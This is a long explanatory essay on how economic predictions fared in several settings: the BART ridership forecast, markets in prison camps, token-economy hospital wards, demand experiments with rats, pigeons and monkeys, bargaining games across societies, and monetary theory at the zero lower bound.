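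Train labelled the calculation plainly and had a good reason to do it, since it tested how well the rest of the model worked. McFadden's 2002 account does not mention the deletion, though he concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. Melvin Webber, a colleague at Berkeley, recalls in ACCESS Magazine that before the trains ran, McFadden had projected about half as many riders as BART itself did. McFadden may well have made that projection, but it can't be the 6.3% in the table.

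The close match was also partly luck. The actual 6.2% was 39 riders among 631 people, and a sample of that size could easily have produced anything from 4% to 8%. The full prediction of 12.3% is well outside that range. It missed by 5.5 percentage points, while the official forecast missed by about eight.

Even that comparison favours the model, because Train used travel times meant to represent the transport network of 1975, while official forecasters had to work from plans. BART intended to run a train on each line every 4.5 minutes, but according to Sherret (1979), in *BART's First Five Years*, trains came every 12 minutes and were slower and less reliable than planned. Train's estimates give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The weight on the interval between buses was −0.0318 a minute, counted over the round trip. If commuters felt the same way about trains, an extra 7.5 minutes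 in each direction would lower v by 0.48, which would reduce a share of 15% to about 10%. So if the official forecast assumed the planned timetable, more than half of its error may have come from trains running less often than planned.

Testing a theory after the event is legitimate, and economists have since tested other structural models this way. If the researcher supplies the true times and costs, any error in the conditional forecast must come from the rest of the reasoning. But such a test doesn't show how accurate a forecast made in 1971 would have been, because the forecaster would also have had to guess the times and costs.

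### Why hardly anyone walked

Train first checked whether the error came from the red-bus problem, or independence of irrelevant alternatives. The formula could easily have given public transport too large a share, because the options included two kinds of bus trip and three kinds of BART trip. Train estimated two other models in which people first decided whether to use public transport and only then which kind. These overestimated public transport's total share by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the simple formula. The red-bus problem therefore explained at most part of the error.

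Kenneth Train tested whether people valued a minute on BART differently from a minute on a bus. He found no significant differences for time on board, the interval between services, waits for connections or walks to the stop. But the sample included only 43 BART riders, so the tests could have missed a real difference.

That left the constant for walking to BART, for which Train had borrowed the value for walking to a bus. When Train fitted a model to choices made after the opening, the constant turned out significantly lower. Something nobody had measured was putting people off. Train wondered whether it was the parking lots around many stations, which make for an unpleasant walk, but the constant combines everything the other variables fail to explain, so its value doesn't show what the cause was.

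A mistake in the data on walks to bus stops probably explains why the model still predicted too many bus riders after the deletion. To describe the buses of 1975, the team took a computer model of the network that planners expected in 1980 and removed the bus lines that did not exist yet, but did not lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. As a result, the average walk to a bus in the data was 1.78 times as long before BART as afterwards, though the bus system had barely changed.

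McFadden concluded that economists should make more use of carefully structured hypothetical choices to learn how people perceive an unfamiliar product. He accepted that people pursue their own interest less consistently than simple theories assume, but he thought forecasts based on those theories would often be about right, because people learn rules that keep their behaviour close to their interest. This argument seems weaker for a new service, because people have had no chance to learn rules for using it.

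### Forecasts for later railways

BART's own planners had expected 258,500 riders a day in 1975, but the trains carried 131,400. Ridership eventually passed the forecast, reaching about 313,000 trips per weekday by the time Webber wrote, some thirty years after the opening, when the district had more lines, worse traffic and a third more people. Webber knew of few later forecasts for other cities that came close to actual ridership, although McFadden's models were publicly available. Miami's planners, for instance, expected about 240,000 riders a day on a line that carried about 35,000 in 1988.

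Pickrell (1992), in *A Desire Named Streetcar*, agreed that better technique would reduce such errors but doubted that it would remove the bias, because the rules for transit grants gave local officials little reason to want accurate information. Suppose a line costs $1 billion, the federal government pays $800 million, and the line is worth only $400 million to the city. The country loses $600 million by building it, but the city gains $200 million and might lose the grant if its forecast were honest.

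Poor inputs are a separate problem, which affects honest forecasters too. Planners usually calculate, in four steps, how many trips people will make, where they will go, which mode they will use and which route they will take. McFadden had already applied his methods to the first three steps in 1971, using data from Pittsburgh, but all four depend on earlier guesses about where people will live and work. Giuliano (1984), in *Standard Transportation Forecasting Techniques*, checked a study from the early 1960s that had forecast travel in the Los Angeles region in 1980. The study put the population 28% too high and the number of jobs 13% too low. It forecast that 32% of households in single-family homes would own two or more cars, but 66% did. Mainly because it underestimated car ownership, it put trips per household about 21% too low. These errors largely cancelled out, so the forecast of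 total trips in the region was only 4% too low, but the local forecasts, which planners would have needed to decide where to put a freeway, were much less accurate.

The steps also run in one direction, so road conditions can't change the predicted number of trips. BART took some drivers off the Bay Bridge, but Sherret found that new car trips appeared to replace theirs. Leaving out this feedback is the same mistake as ignoring traffic in a forecast about driverless cars, and a more accurate model of how commuters choose between car and train wouldn't correct it.

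The direction of the errors helps distinguish these explanations. The Los Angeles inputs were too high in some places and too low in others, as we would expect if the errors came from ignorance. Rail forecasts were usually too high, which the grants explain more easily. But the Berkeley researchers' full prediction was also more than 80% too high, even though they were not promoting a railway and knew roughly what service BART was running. They had treated the new trains as buses with different times and costs, and an honest planner in another city could easily have done the same.

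## Economic theory among prisoners, patients, animals and small-scale societies

BART was a new railway, but its commuters had lived with prices and wages all their lives. Economists often claim that their theory applies more widely, to anyone with limited means and competing wants. Researchers have tested this claim in prisons, on psychiatric wards, on caged animals and among people who rarely use money. The results bear on forecasts about new institutions and new kinds of agent, for which forecasters usually have no earlier record to consult.

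### Prices in a prisoner-of-war camp

During the Second World War, Allied officers in Italian and German camps traded their rations and the contents of Red Cross parcels. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes camps of 1,200 to 2,500 men where everyone received roughly equal supplies and the captors paid nobody for work. Within about a month the prisoners were quoting prices in cigarettes, and even non-smokers accepted cigarettes as money.

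Much of what followed matched textbook economics. Prices rose sharply when a large delivery of cigarettes, the camp's currency, arrived, and fell as the men smoked them. Buyers paid with the worst brands and kept the best to smoke. One prisoner who spoke Urdu bought meat from the Sikhs and sold them butter and jam. As others joined in, prices in the Indian wing moved closer to those elsewhere. In February 1945, when a loaf of bread cost about 40 cigarettes and a bar of chocolate 15, a German driver began to give a loaf for a bar. Prisoners who knew about this sold bread and bought chocolate, and the price gap narrowed.

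A simple theory of money did fail once, in August 1944, when the supplies of food and of cigarettes, which served as money, both halved. The prisoners expected prices to stay the same, but food became slightly cheaper because the men were less willing to cut down on smoking than on food. This is easy to explain afterwards, but predicting it would have required knowing how badly smokers want cigarettes.

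The prisoners also believed that everything had a "just price", roughly what it fetched when cigarettes were plentiful, and they resented anyone who sold for less. The camp shop issued a scale of recommended prices, and its managers could cross out advertisements that departed from the scale by more than 5%. This worked until the August cuts changed the relative values of foods. German margarine, worthless while there was Canadian butter, now had a price, and the price of chocolate fell. The scale hardly changed, so trade moved to the black market and the authorities gave up.

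Radford wrote after the event and could choose the best examples. The prisoners had also grown up with shops and money, so their behaviour is evidence of how people used to such things act under a new institution. The officers' camps were also orderly, and some others were not. A New Zealand war history at NZETC, an online text collection, confirms that cigarettes would buy anything in most camps for other ranks, but adds that at Lamsdorf a gang with razors intimidated the prisoners' own officials for a time. Supply and demand are a poor guide to who gets goods when some people can take them by force.

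### Patients with tokens

In the 1970s some psychiatric hospitals ran token economies, in which patients earned tokens for chores and spent them on the ward. Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and colleagues used one at Central Islip, in New York, to test the theory of consumer demand. They doubled or halved the token prices of groups of goods from week to week and recorded what 38 long-term patients bought over seven weeks.

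The theory rules out certain combinations of purchases, though it does not predict what a patient will buy. Suppose, with invented prices, that coffee costs one token and a cigarette two, and that a patient spends 12 tokens on two coffees and five cigarettes. The next week the prices are swapped, and the patient spends 12 tokens on five coffees and two cigarettes. Each week's purchases would have cost only nine tokens in the other week. The patient has therefore rejected each bundle in favour of the other when both were affordable, and no stable set of tastes can explain that. Economists call the general rule against such reversals the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Many of the patients broke it at least once, but small errors in the records could account for most of the violations.

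The ward was an unusually good laboratory because the researchers could see nearly everything the patients bought. When some purchases go unrecorded, choices that look inconsistent might prove consistent once those purchases are counted. For this reason the economist James Cox argued in 1997 that the ward's data allowed a proper test and most other data did not. In *Afriat in the Lab*, Heufer and van Bruggen (2016) have since proved that unrecorded purchases do not undermine the test in an ordinary laboratory experiment if prices and spending outside the laboratory stay the same while it runs.

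Passing the test is a modest achievement, but people who are not in hospital often fail it too. The share of subjects who violate the axiom has ranged from about 10% to 75% in laboratory experiments. By 2025 experimenters had also found that most people choosing between gambles depart more from basic requirements, such as ranking the options consistently, than from the part of the theory that economists have argued about most. Researchers now run the same tests on language models, and the results vary with the prompt and the model version, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

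Token economies also let researchers study inequality where many of its suspected causes are absent. Some economists had doubted that differences in ability and willingness to work could alone make incomes as unequal as they are in the United States. Kagel and Battalio (1980), in *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, compared earnings at Central Islip and in a Toronto experiment where volunteers lived for 98 days and wove belts for $2.50 each. Discrimination, monopoly and the cost of training played little or no part in either place, yet incomes were about as unequal as in national economies. The result refutes the claim that incomes must be more equal in such conditions, but it does not show what causes inequality in the United States.

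### Rats and pigeons on a budget

Kagel, Battalio and their collaborators also experimented on animals. They gave a rat a fixed number of lever presses a day as its income and set prices by varying how much food or drink each press delivered. In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (1975), they reported that the animals bought more of a good when its price fell and less when it rose. In *Demand Curves for Animal Consumers* (1981), they found the same whether or not they adjusted the animal's income to make up for the price change.

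Pigeons gave similar results in the role of workers. The experimenters let four birds settle into a routine of pecking, then halved the wage and gave each bird half its usual food free. A bird that did the same work as before would still get the same amount of food. A bird that worked more would get less food than the old wage had offered for that much work, and it had already turned down the old offer. A consistent bird should therefore work less or the same, and all four worked less. In further tests, the birds' behaviour was unstable at the highest wage.

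Other results surprised the experimenters. When they sharply changed the relative price of food and water, hungry and thirsty rats left part of their income unspent and lost a lot of weight. Some animals did not fully resume their old habits when the old prices returned. Kagel and Battalio admitted that nothing in the theory had led them to expect the unspent income.

In 1962 Gary Becker pointed out that even a consumer who chooses at random will, on average, buy more of a good when it gets cheaper. For example, a rat that divides 60 presses at random between two drinks will use an average of 30 on each. If a press for root beer then delivers two drops instead of one, the rat will get an average of 60 drops instead of 30. It has no preference for root beer, but its budget of presses now buys more of it. A forecaster can therefore expect demand to fall as price rises among almost any agents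 that have a budget and spend it. The rats with unspent presses did not meet the second condition.

How much demand responds to a price change is harder to predict. Becker's random consumer always spends half its income on each good, but real consumers do not. Van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher (2015), in *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats’ Choices between Differently Priced Commodities*, trained eight rats to poke their noses into a hole for chocolate and vanilla soymilk, at three to five pokes a serving. When the required number of pokes changed, the rats responded differently if their budget was also adjusted so that they could still get the servings they had chosen before. The difference appeared early in each session, long before the budget could run out, so it did not come just from being able to get more servings at the end. Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons’ Demand and Preference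 for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, fitted demand curves that accounted for over 90% of the variation in how pigeons worked for coloured tokens. They fitted those curves to behaviour they had already observed, whereas a forecaster would have had to guess the shape.

### The search for a good that sells more when it gets dearer

Standard theory allows an exception to the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose a very poor family lives on rice and a little meat. If rice becomes more expensive, the family may have to give up the meat and buy more rice instead. Economists call rice in this case a Giffen good, and for a long time they had no convincing example. McDonough (2003), in *Of Rats and Economists*, describes how Battalio, Kagel and Carl Kogut used the new animal experiments to look for one in 1991.

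They gave six rats a choice between root beer and bitter quinine water, their only liquids. At first each rat had 110 presses, and a press bought twice as much quinine water as root beer. The experimenters then cut the rats' income to between 59 and 80 presses, so that a rat could drink as much as before only by giving up root beer. Finally they made quinine water a third cheaper. Maloney (2002), in *Experimental Test of the Giffen Good*, reproduces the results of that last step:

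| Rat | Quinine water at the higher price (cc) | At the lower price (cc) | Significance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 531 | 4.92 | 4.95 | 0.95 |
| 532 | 7.74 | 6.87 | 0.12 |
| 533 | 5.12 | 6.54 | 0.08 |
| 541 | 5.80 | 7.89 | 0.01 |
| 542 | 7.08 | 4.38 | below 0.01 |
| 543 | 5.86 | 4.74 | 0.04 |

Three rats drank less quinine water when it got cheaper, though for rat 532 the change could easily be chance. Rat 543 behaved much like the poor family. At the higher price it drank about 6.7 cc in all, nearly all of it quinine water. After the price cut it could get its liquid for fewer presses, and it used the presses it saved to get root beer. It then drank about 6.9 cc in all, almost a third of it root beer. A rat that pressed levers at random would not, on average, drink less quinine water when it got cheaper, so these results are better evidence of preferences than an ordinary demand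 curve is.

Maloney was not fully convinced. Theory requires that if a good becomes cheaper and the buyer's income is adjusted to cancel the gain, the buyer takes more of it. Two of three ways of calculating this effect gave it the wrong sign for two of the three Giffen rats. Rat 532 failed a direct test, and the results for the others were not significant. Some rats also behaved differently when the experimenters repeated a test.

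Two other studies provide some support. *Quinine Pellets as an Inferior Good and a Giffen Good in Rats* (Hastjarjo, Silberberg and Hursh, 1990) had already reported Giffen behaviour with bitter food pellets. More importantly, Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, subsidised staple foods for extremely poor households in China and found strong evidence of Giffen behaviour for rice in Hunan and weaker evidence for wheat in Gansu. Households' responses depended heavily on how poor they were. Theory correctly described the conditions in which to look for the effect, but not which households or rats would show it.

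### Monkeys that buy and gamble

Capuchin monkeys are closer to people and can learn to use money. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* reports that a group learned with little training to swap small metal tokens for food. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, then varied the monkeys' wealth and the prices they faced. According to the review *Nonhuman gamblers*, each monkey started with 12 tokens and could spend them with either of two experimenters. The monkeys responded to these changes as the theory of demand predicts.

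The monkeys' behavior fit the theory less well when experimenters showed them a different amount of food from what they handed over. The Russell Sage Foundation describes a test in which one researcher showed a monkey two pieces of apple but gave it only one, while another showed one piece and gave it. Both trades cost a token and yielded one piece, so a monkey that cares only about what it eats should be indifferent. The monkeys strongly preferred the second researcher. Chen and colleagues took this as loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, and suggested that it may be innate.

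Alan Silberberg and colleagues offered a more mundane explanation in 2008. Taking away a piece of apple makes the monkey wait longer for its food, and their experiments with monkeys and humans were consistent with an aversion to waiting. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* later found that capuchins did not share the common human tendency to think better of a product because it is expensive. The dispute over the monkeys' motives doesn't affect the earlier finding about prices, because they would have a budget with either motive.

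### Markets without clever traders

Vernon Smith began running markets in his classroom in the 1950s. He gave each buyer a card showing the most they could pay for one unit, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. The students called out bids and offers, and anyone could accept one. Nobody knew what was on the other cards, but over a few rounds prices usually settled close to the point where supply equalled demand. Smith's former teacher, Edward Chamberlin, had run a similar market in which students walked around and haggled in pairs, and had found prices further from that point. The main apparent difference between the two markets was their rules. Radford saw something similar in the camps. Prices converged where there were notice boards, but in a transit camp without them a tin of salmon that cost 20 cigarettes at one end of a hut could cost 18 or 22 at the other.

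In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran market experiments with computer programs instead of students. The programs made bids and offers at random and did not learn. Their only rule was never to trade at a loss. In each of five markets, these "zero-intelligence" traders obtained at least 97% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Without the rule against losses, they obtained less than half of the possible gains in one of the markets.

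A small invented market helps explain this. Four buyers value a good at $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four sellers have costs of $3, $5, $7 and $9. Theory predicts two trades at a price between $6 and $7, with a combined gain of $10, and no trade for the $4 buyer. That buyer can never bid above $4, so only the $3 seller could accept, and buyers with higher values will often bid more first. The $9 seller is in a similar position, since only the $10 buyer could accept and sellers with lower costs will often ask for less first. The traders with the most to gain usually trade early. The remaining traders have values and costs near the predicted price, so later trades take place close to it.

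Dave Cliff showed in 1997, however, that random traders miss the right price when the supply and demand curves are lopsided. If many sellers all have a cost of $3 and there are few buyers, competition should bring the price down to $3. Random sellers keep asking for more because none of them tries to undercut the rest. People do undercut one another, so in this case traders need at least a little intelligence for the prediction to hold.

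More intelligence can also make economic theory's predictions less accurate. In 1988 Smith and two colleagues let people trade a share that paid an average of 24 cents in each of 15 rounds and was then worthless. The share was worth $3.60 at the start and a known amount less each round, yet in many sessions its price rose far above that value and then crashed. Coffee's value to someone who will drink it does not depend on other traders, but the price someone will pay for a share may depend on what they expect the next buyer to pay, and supply and demand alone do not determine that expectation.

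### Dividing money in fifteen societies

Economists had much less success predicting how people bargain. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Selfish players should offer almost nothing and accept almost anything, but students in industrial countries had long been offering more, typically 40% to 50%. In the late 1990s Joseph Henrich and colleagues, most of them anthropologists, ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes that were substantial by local standards.

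Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The prediction that players would be selfish failed in every society, though in different ways. Machiguenga players rejected only one of 21 offers, much as selfish players would, but proposers still offered about a quarter. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often rejected offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it, which may explain the rejections.

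A person's age, sex or wealth did little to predict their offers, and differences between societies predicted them better. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. Lamalera whalers have to hunt in large crews, and they divide the meat by detailed rules, while a Machiguenga family can do most of its work alone. Market trade and cooperation outside the family together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in average offers in the first analysis, and closer to half in a later one. Players may have treated the unfamiliar game as a case of something they already knew.

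The first round of experiments compared average results from only fifteen societies, which the researchers ranked partly by their own judgment. In 2010 Henrich and colleagues reported a second round with a better measure of market integration, the share of calories that people bought instead of growing or catching. Greater market integration was again associated with fairer offers. But in 2011 Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace reported that cooperation varied among villages of a single Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, about as much as it had among whole societies. Differences that look cultural may therefore come partly from local conditions, such as the size of a village and who has recently moved there.

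The human players in these games departed from the theory's predictions more than the rats did. How strange an agent seems is therefore a poor guide to whether a prediction about it will hold. It is more useful to know whether the prediction depends on constraints, such as a budget or a trading rule, or on an assumption about what the agent wants.

### Fair-minded people in a competitive market

In a study published in 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues used two games to test constraints and motives in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. In the ultimatum game, offers differed from city to city, and the prediction that players act selfishly failed in all four. In the second game, nine buyers each bid for a single object that was worth the same to all of them, and the seller could accept or reject the highest bid. Theory predicts that the seller will get nearly all of its value, and within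 ten rounds this happened in every city.

Buyers in the second game may care just as much about fairness. Suppose the object is worth $10 and one buyer thinks a fair price is $5. If somebody else bids $8, the fair-minded buyer gets nothing and the seller still does very well. No single buyer can bring about an equal split, so a taste for fairness has little effect on the price. In the ultimatum game, a player who dislikes an unfair offer can reject it and leave both players with nothing. The prison camp's just price failed for much the same reason as the $5 bid, since someone was always willing to sell for less. Lin and colleagues found a similar contrast in a 2020 analysis of about 2,000 classroom experiments from several countries. Trading prices were consistently close to equilibrium, while players in the ultimatum game accepted equal splits more readily than slightly unequal ones.

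A forecast that rests on constraints is only as reliable as the assumption that they will last, and the people subject to them may try to change them. Before the main experiments in Toronto, the researchers ran a pilot study in which they set the wage and planned to observe how much people worked. Halfway through, the volunteers went on strike for higher pay, and the researchers raised the wage.

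## Interest rates at and below zero after 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 pushed short-term interest rates to a level at which economists had very little data, but left people's tastes and most of their institutions unchanged. Within months the main central banks had cut their rates almost to zero. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, kept its rate there for seven years, and Japanese rates had been near zero since 1995. Economists had already worked out in theory what should happen in these conditions, and several of their predictions contradicted what they expected in normal times.

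### How low rates can go

Economists thought of zero as a floor because savers can hold banknotes. Someone who lends $100 at −2% gets back $98 after a year, while someone who puts $100 in a drawer still has $100. Krugman (1998), in *It's Baaack*, a paper on Japan's slump, wrote that the interest rate "cannot go negative", because money would then be a better asset than bonds. Several central banks later set negative rates anyway:

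| | Lowest policy rate | Years below zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | −0.75% | 2012–2022, with a break in 2014 |
| Switzerland | −0.75% | 2015–2022 |
| Euro area | −0.5% | 2014–2022 |
| Sweden | −0.5% | 2015–2020 |
| Japan | −0.1% | 2016–2024 |

Savers can keep a few banknotes in a drawer for free, but a pension fund with a billion francs in notes needs a vault, guards and insurance, and can't easily pay its bills in cash. It will accept a small loss on bank deposits to avoid holding notes. Central banks also exempted part of commercial banks' deposits from negative rates, and most commercial banks didn't charge ordinary savers, who could have switched to notes most easily. So the record doesn't show how low rates could go before people emptied their accounts.

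The error was less than one percentage point, and anyone who had considered the cost of storing cash could have anticipated it. It was also small compared with the cuts that central banks would have liked to make. In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed calculated that the Fed's usual response to inflation and unemployment implied a rate of about −5%. Economists now often speak of an "effective" lower bound slightly below zero, and otherwise use the same theory.

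They were much less accurate about how often rates would reach the floor. Central banks had settled on inflation targets of 2% partly because simulations suggested that spells at zero would then be rare and brief. Krugman (2018), in *It's Baaack, Twenty Years Later*, points out that the United States spent seven years at zero despite such a target, and that the euro area was still there when he wrote.

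### The standard model at zero

Most of the predictions come from the New Keynesian model, in which households plan their spending years ahead and firms change their prices only now and then. Economists had built it partly to meet the Lucas critique, by deriving behaviour from tastes and constraints. McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson (2015), in *The Power of Forward Guidance Revisited*, reduce it to two equations:

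output gap = expected output gap next period − σ × (interest rate − expected inflation − natural rate)

inflation = β × expected inflation next period + κ × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy would produce if prices were fully flexible. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, which is the cost of spending now instead of later. The natural rate is the real interest rate that keeps the output gap at zero. σ measures how readily people shift spending over time, κ measures how strongly prices respond to demand, and β is a discount factor slightly below one.

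Suppose that frightened households want to save more, so that the natural rate falls to −2% for two years and then recovers. Let σ be 1 and κ be 0.5, and ignore discounting. A central bank that could set its rate at −2% would prevent any slump. If it has to stop at zero, the real rate in the second year is two points too high, output is 2% too low, and prices fall by 1%. In the first year, output is 5% too low. Two points of that shortfall arise because people expect to spend less the next year, two because the rate is stuck at zero, and one because the expected fall in prices raises the real rate.

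In normal times a central bank raises its interest rate by more than any rise in inflation, so news of higher inflation makes borrowing more expensive in real terms and reduces spending. When the rate is at zero, the central bank doesn't react, so the same news makes borrowing cheaper. Anything that raises expected inflation, even a disaster, should therefore raise output.

### Money creation and the 2010 letter

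In early 1998 Krugman set out to show that the Bank of Japan could end the country's slump if it tried harder. Like almost all economists, he believed that creating money eventually raises prices. But his model led him to a different conclusion.

Suppose a central bank creates $1,000 and uses it to buy a Treasury bill from a commercial bank. If bills pay 5%, the commercial bank has idle money and a reason to lend it. If bills pay nothing, the bank has swapped one asset that pays nothing for another, and may as well leave the money where it is. Krugman concluded that even very large purchases would do almost nothing for prices if people expected the central bank to withdraw the money after the slump. An increase they believed to be permanent would still work, because it would make them expect higher prices later. The central bank therefore had to "credibly promise to be irresponsible".

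The prediction drew on some evidence from the 1930s as well as on deduction. American Treasury bills paid an average of 0.014% in 1940. The monetary base (cash plus the reserves that banks hold at the central bank) had risen steeply through the decade. M2, a measure of broad money that includes most bank deposits, fell by more than a third and took until 1939 to recover. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had blamed the Fed for letting broad money shrink, but in Krugman's model a central bank may be unable to increase broad money when interest rates are at zero, even if the banks are healthy.

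Other economists disagreed at once. Kenneth Rogoff, who discussed the paper, was quite confident that expected inflation would rise if the Bank of Japan increased the money supply by 25% and bought government debt with it. On 15 November 2010, when the Fed was starting a second round of bond purchases, 23 people warned its chairman, Ben Bernanke, in an open letter that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" and doubted that they would help employment (Manhattan Institute, *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*). The signatories included the Stanford economist John Taylor and the hedge-fund manager Cliff Asness (InvestmentNews, *Asness, economists look to sink QE2*, 2010).

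Bank reserves rose from $10 billion in August 2008 to $2,759 billion in August 2014 (Cochrane 2018, *Michelson-Morley, Fisher, and Occam*). The monetary base grew almost fivefold, to about $4 trillion. Consumer prices rose by about 2% a year in the four years after the letter. The signatories had warned only of a risk, without giving its size or date, so no outcome could strictly refute the warning, and several still stood by it in 2014. But four years of ordinary inflation were much more likely if Krugman was right than if the signatories were.

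Martin Feldstein argued in 2013 that banks kept the money instead of lending it because the Fed had begun to pay them interest on their reserves. This can't fully explain the result, because the Bank of Japan paid no such interest during its own purchases in the 2000s, and they had equally little effect. M2 did grow far less than the monetary base, which Krugman also counts as a success, but it still grew by 6% or 7% a year, a normal pace. He did better on government borrowing. The model implied that large deficits would not push up interest rates while there was too much saving, and ten-year Treasury yields averaged under 2% in 2012, after four years of very large deficits.

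The advice to promise to be irresponsible has been tested less, because few central bankers wanted to follow it. Japan came closest to doing so after Shinzo Abe became prime minister in 2012. The yen fell and national income in money terms began to grow, but by 2018 the Bank of Japan had still not reached its inflation target of 2%.

### Government spending

The multiplier is the rise in national output when the government spends one more dollar. It is usually below one in the New Keynesian model, because the central bank responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages private spending. When interest rates are at zero, the central bank has no reason to raise them in response. The multiplier was exactly one in Krugman's 1998 model. In 2011 Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo got a multiplier of 3.7 from a simple version of the New Keynesian model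 in which spending also raised expected inflation.

The European debt panic after 2009 was a rough experiment, because some governments had to cut spending much harder than others. Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that growth fell short of forecasts by about one percentage point for each extra 1% of national income that a government planned to save. The forecasters had apparently assumed multipliers of about 0.5, and the IMF put the true values between 0.9 and 1.7. Krugman reads a similar comparison for 2009 to 2013 as evidence of a multiplier above one, but concedes that some of the countries with the harshest cuts had other troubles. These countries were also a poor test of the zero bound, since the European Central Bank still had room to raise and lower its rates, and raised them twice in 2011.

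Longer records give a similar range. In 2018 Wataru Miyamoto, Thuy Lan Nguyen and Dmitriy Sergeyev estimated that Japan's immediate multiplier was 1.5 when interest rates were at zero and 0.6 at other times. Valerie Ramey and Sarah Zubairy, using more than a century of American data, found multipliers mostly below one, though a few of their estimates for periods when rates were near zero reached 1.5. The theory seems to have been right that spending raises output more when rates are at zero, but the estimates are far below 3.7.

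### Earthquakes and oil

One of the model's stranger results is what Gauti Eggertsson called the "paradox of toil". If everyone decides to work more when interest rates are at zero, wages and prices fall, the expected fall in prices raises the real interest rate, and people end up producing less. By the same reasoning, a shock that makes production more costly should raise output. Wieland (2017), in *Are Negative Supply Shocks Expansionary at the Zero Lower Bound?*, shows that extra government spending and a fall in productivity enter the simple model in the same way, since both raise firms' costs. The government spending multiplier can therefore exceed one in that model only if harmful supply shocks raise output.

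An earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011, when interest rates there were almost zero. In a larger New Keynesian model, destroying 1% of the country's buildings and equipment raises output by almost 2% if interest rates stay fixed for long enough. Wieland first checked that the real interest rate had fallen, as the theory requires. Forecasts of inflation for 2011 had risen by 0.3 percentage points, and the yield on ten-year government bonds had slipped from 1.30% to 1.22%. But industrial production dropped by 6.4% in a month. Forecasters had expected the economy to grow by 1.5% in 2011, and it shrank by 0.4%.

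The tsunami also cut off electricity and broke supply chains, and a factory without power can't respond to cheap credit. Oil shocks are a fairer test because they make production more expensive without stopping it. Wieland measured them as unexpected changes in world oil production. After a typical harmful shock with interest rates at zero, Japanese industrial production was 0.6% lower within two months, and unemployment was 0.09 percentage points higher after ten months. The effects were smaller in normal times, though the difference could be due to chance.

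Miyamoto, Nguyen and Sergeyev (2026), in *How Oil Shocks Propagate*, reached the opposite result. They identified shocks from the movement of oil futures prices on days when the oil exporters' organisation OPEC announced its production plans. A shock that raised the price of oil by 10% had these effects on industrial production:

| | At zero | In normal times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, after a year | up about 1% | down over 1% |
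| United States | up nearly 0.8% after 16 months | down by up to 0.9% |

Britain showed a similar pattern. When Miyamoto and colleagues switched to Wieland's kind of shock, the difference between periods with interest rates at zero and normal times was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that those shocks hardly moved the price of oil, and in Wieland's estimates a typical one raised it by only about 1%. A third way of identifying shocks supported their original result. But they found no such difference for Canada or the euro area, where interest rates had also been nearly constant for long periods. In Japan, actual inflation rose less when rates were at zero than in normal times.

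The evidence on helpful shocks is also mixed. Garin, Lester and Sims (2016), in *Are Supply Shocks Contractionary at the ZLB?*, found that productivity gains raised American output more when interest rates were at zero than at other times, which contradicts the model, but also lowered inflation more, which agrees with it. The paradox of toil looked refuted in 2017, but at least for oil it is now an open question.

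### Promises about distant interest rates

A central bank that can't cut its rate today can still promise to keep it low later, a policy called forward guidance. In 2003 Eggertsson and Michael Woodford showed that such a promise could be very powerful in the New Keynesian model. In one simulation by McKay and colleagues, output would fall by 4% during five years of zero rates, but a promise to hold rates there for just over three more quarters prevents the entire fall.

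These promises have a larger effect the further ahead they apply. Suppose the central bank announces that the real interest rate will be one percentage point lower for a single quarter, five years from now. The lower rate makes spending before that quarter more attractive relative to spending after it, but does not change the choice between any two earlier dates. Households therefore raise their spending by 1% at once and keep it at that level for five years. Inflation today depends on the sum of all expected output gaps, slightly discounted, so it rises about 18 times as much as it would if the central bank made the same cut now. If the promise concerned a quarter infinitely far in the future, inflation would rise 100 times as much as after an immediate cut.

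Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson (2023), in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle*, compared the model with surveys of professional forecasters. After the Fed's announcements, the forecasters raised their expectations of output and inflation, but the increases were only 1/28 as large for output and 1/8 as large for inflation as standard models imply. This was a much worse failure than the disputed results on oil. Economists had reason to suspect it even without the surveys, and versions of the puzzle were circulating by 2012, because modellers had found that a promise of about two years of low rates could make output and inflation explode in their simulations.

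### Cochrane's argument from quiet inflation

John Cochrane argues that inflation stayed quiet while interest rates were near zero, and that this counts against three theories. He compares those years to the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether and did not detect it.

In older Keynesian models, people expect last year's inflation to continue. If prices fall by 1% while the interest rate is stuck at zero, people expect another fall, the real rate rises, demand weakens and prices fall faster, without limit. Japan had slight deflation for almost two decades and never went into this spiral. Monetarists had expected the growth in reserves to cause soaring inflation, which didn't happen either. The New Keynesian model correctly implies that inflation doesn't spiral, but it also implies that if the central bank never reacts to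 inflation, many inflation rates can be self-fulfilling. Inflation might then jump from one rate to another for no reason, but American inflation was if anything steadier than before.

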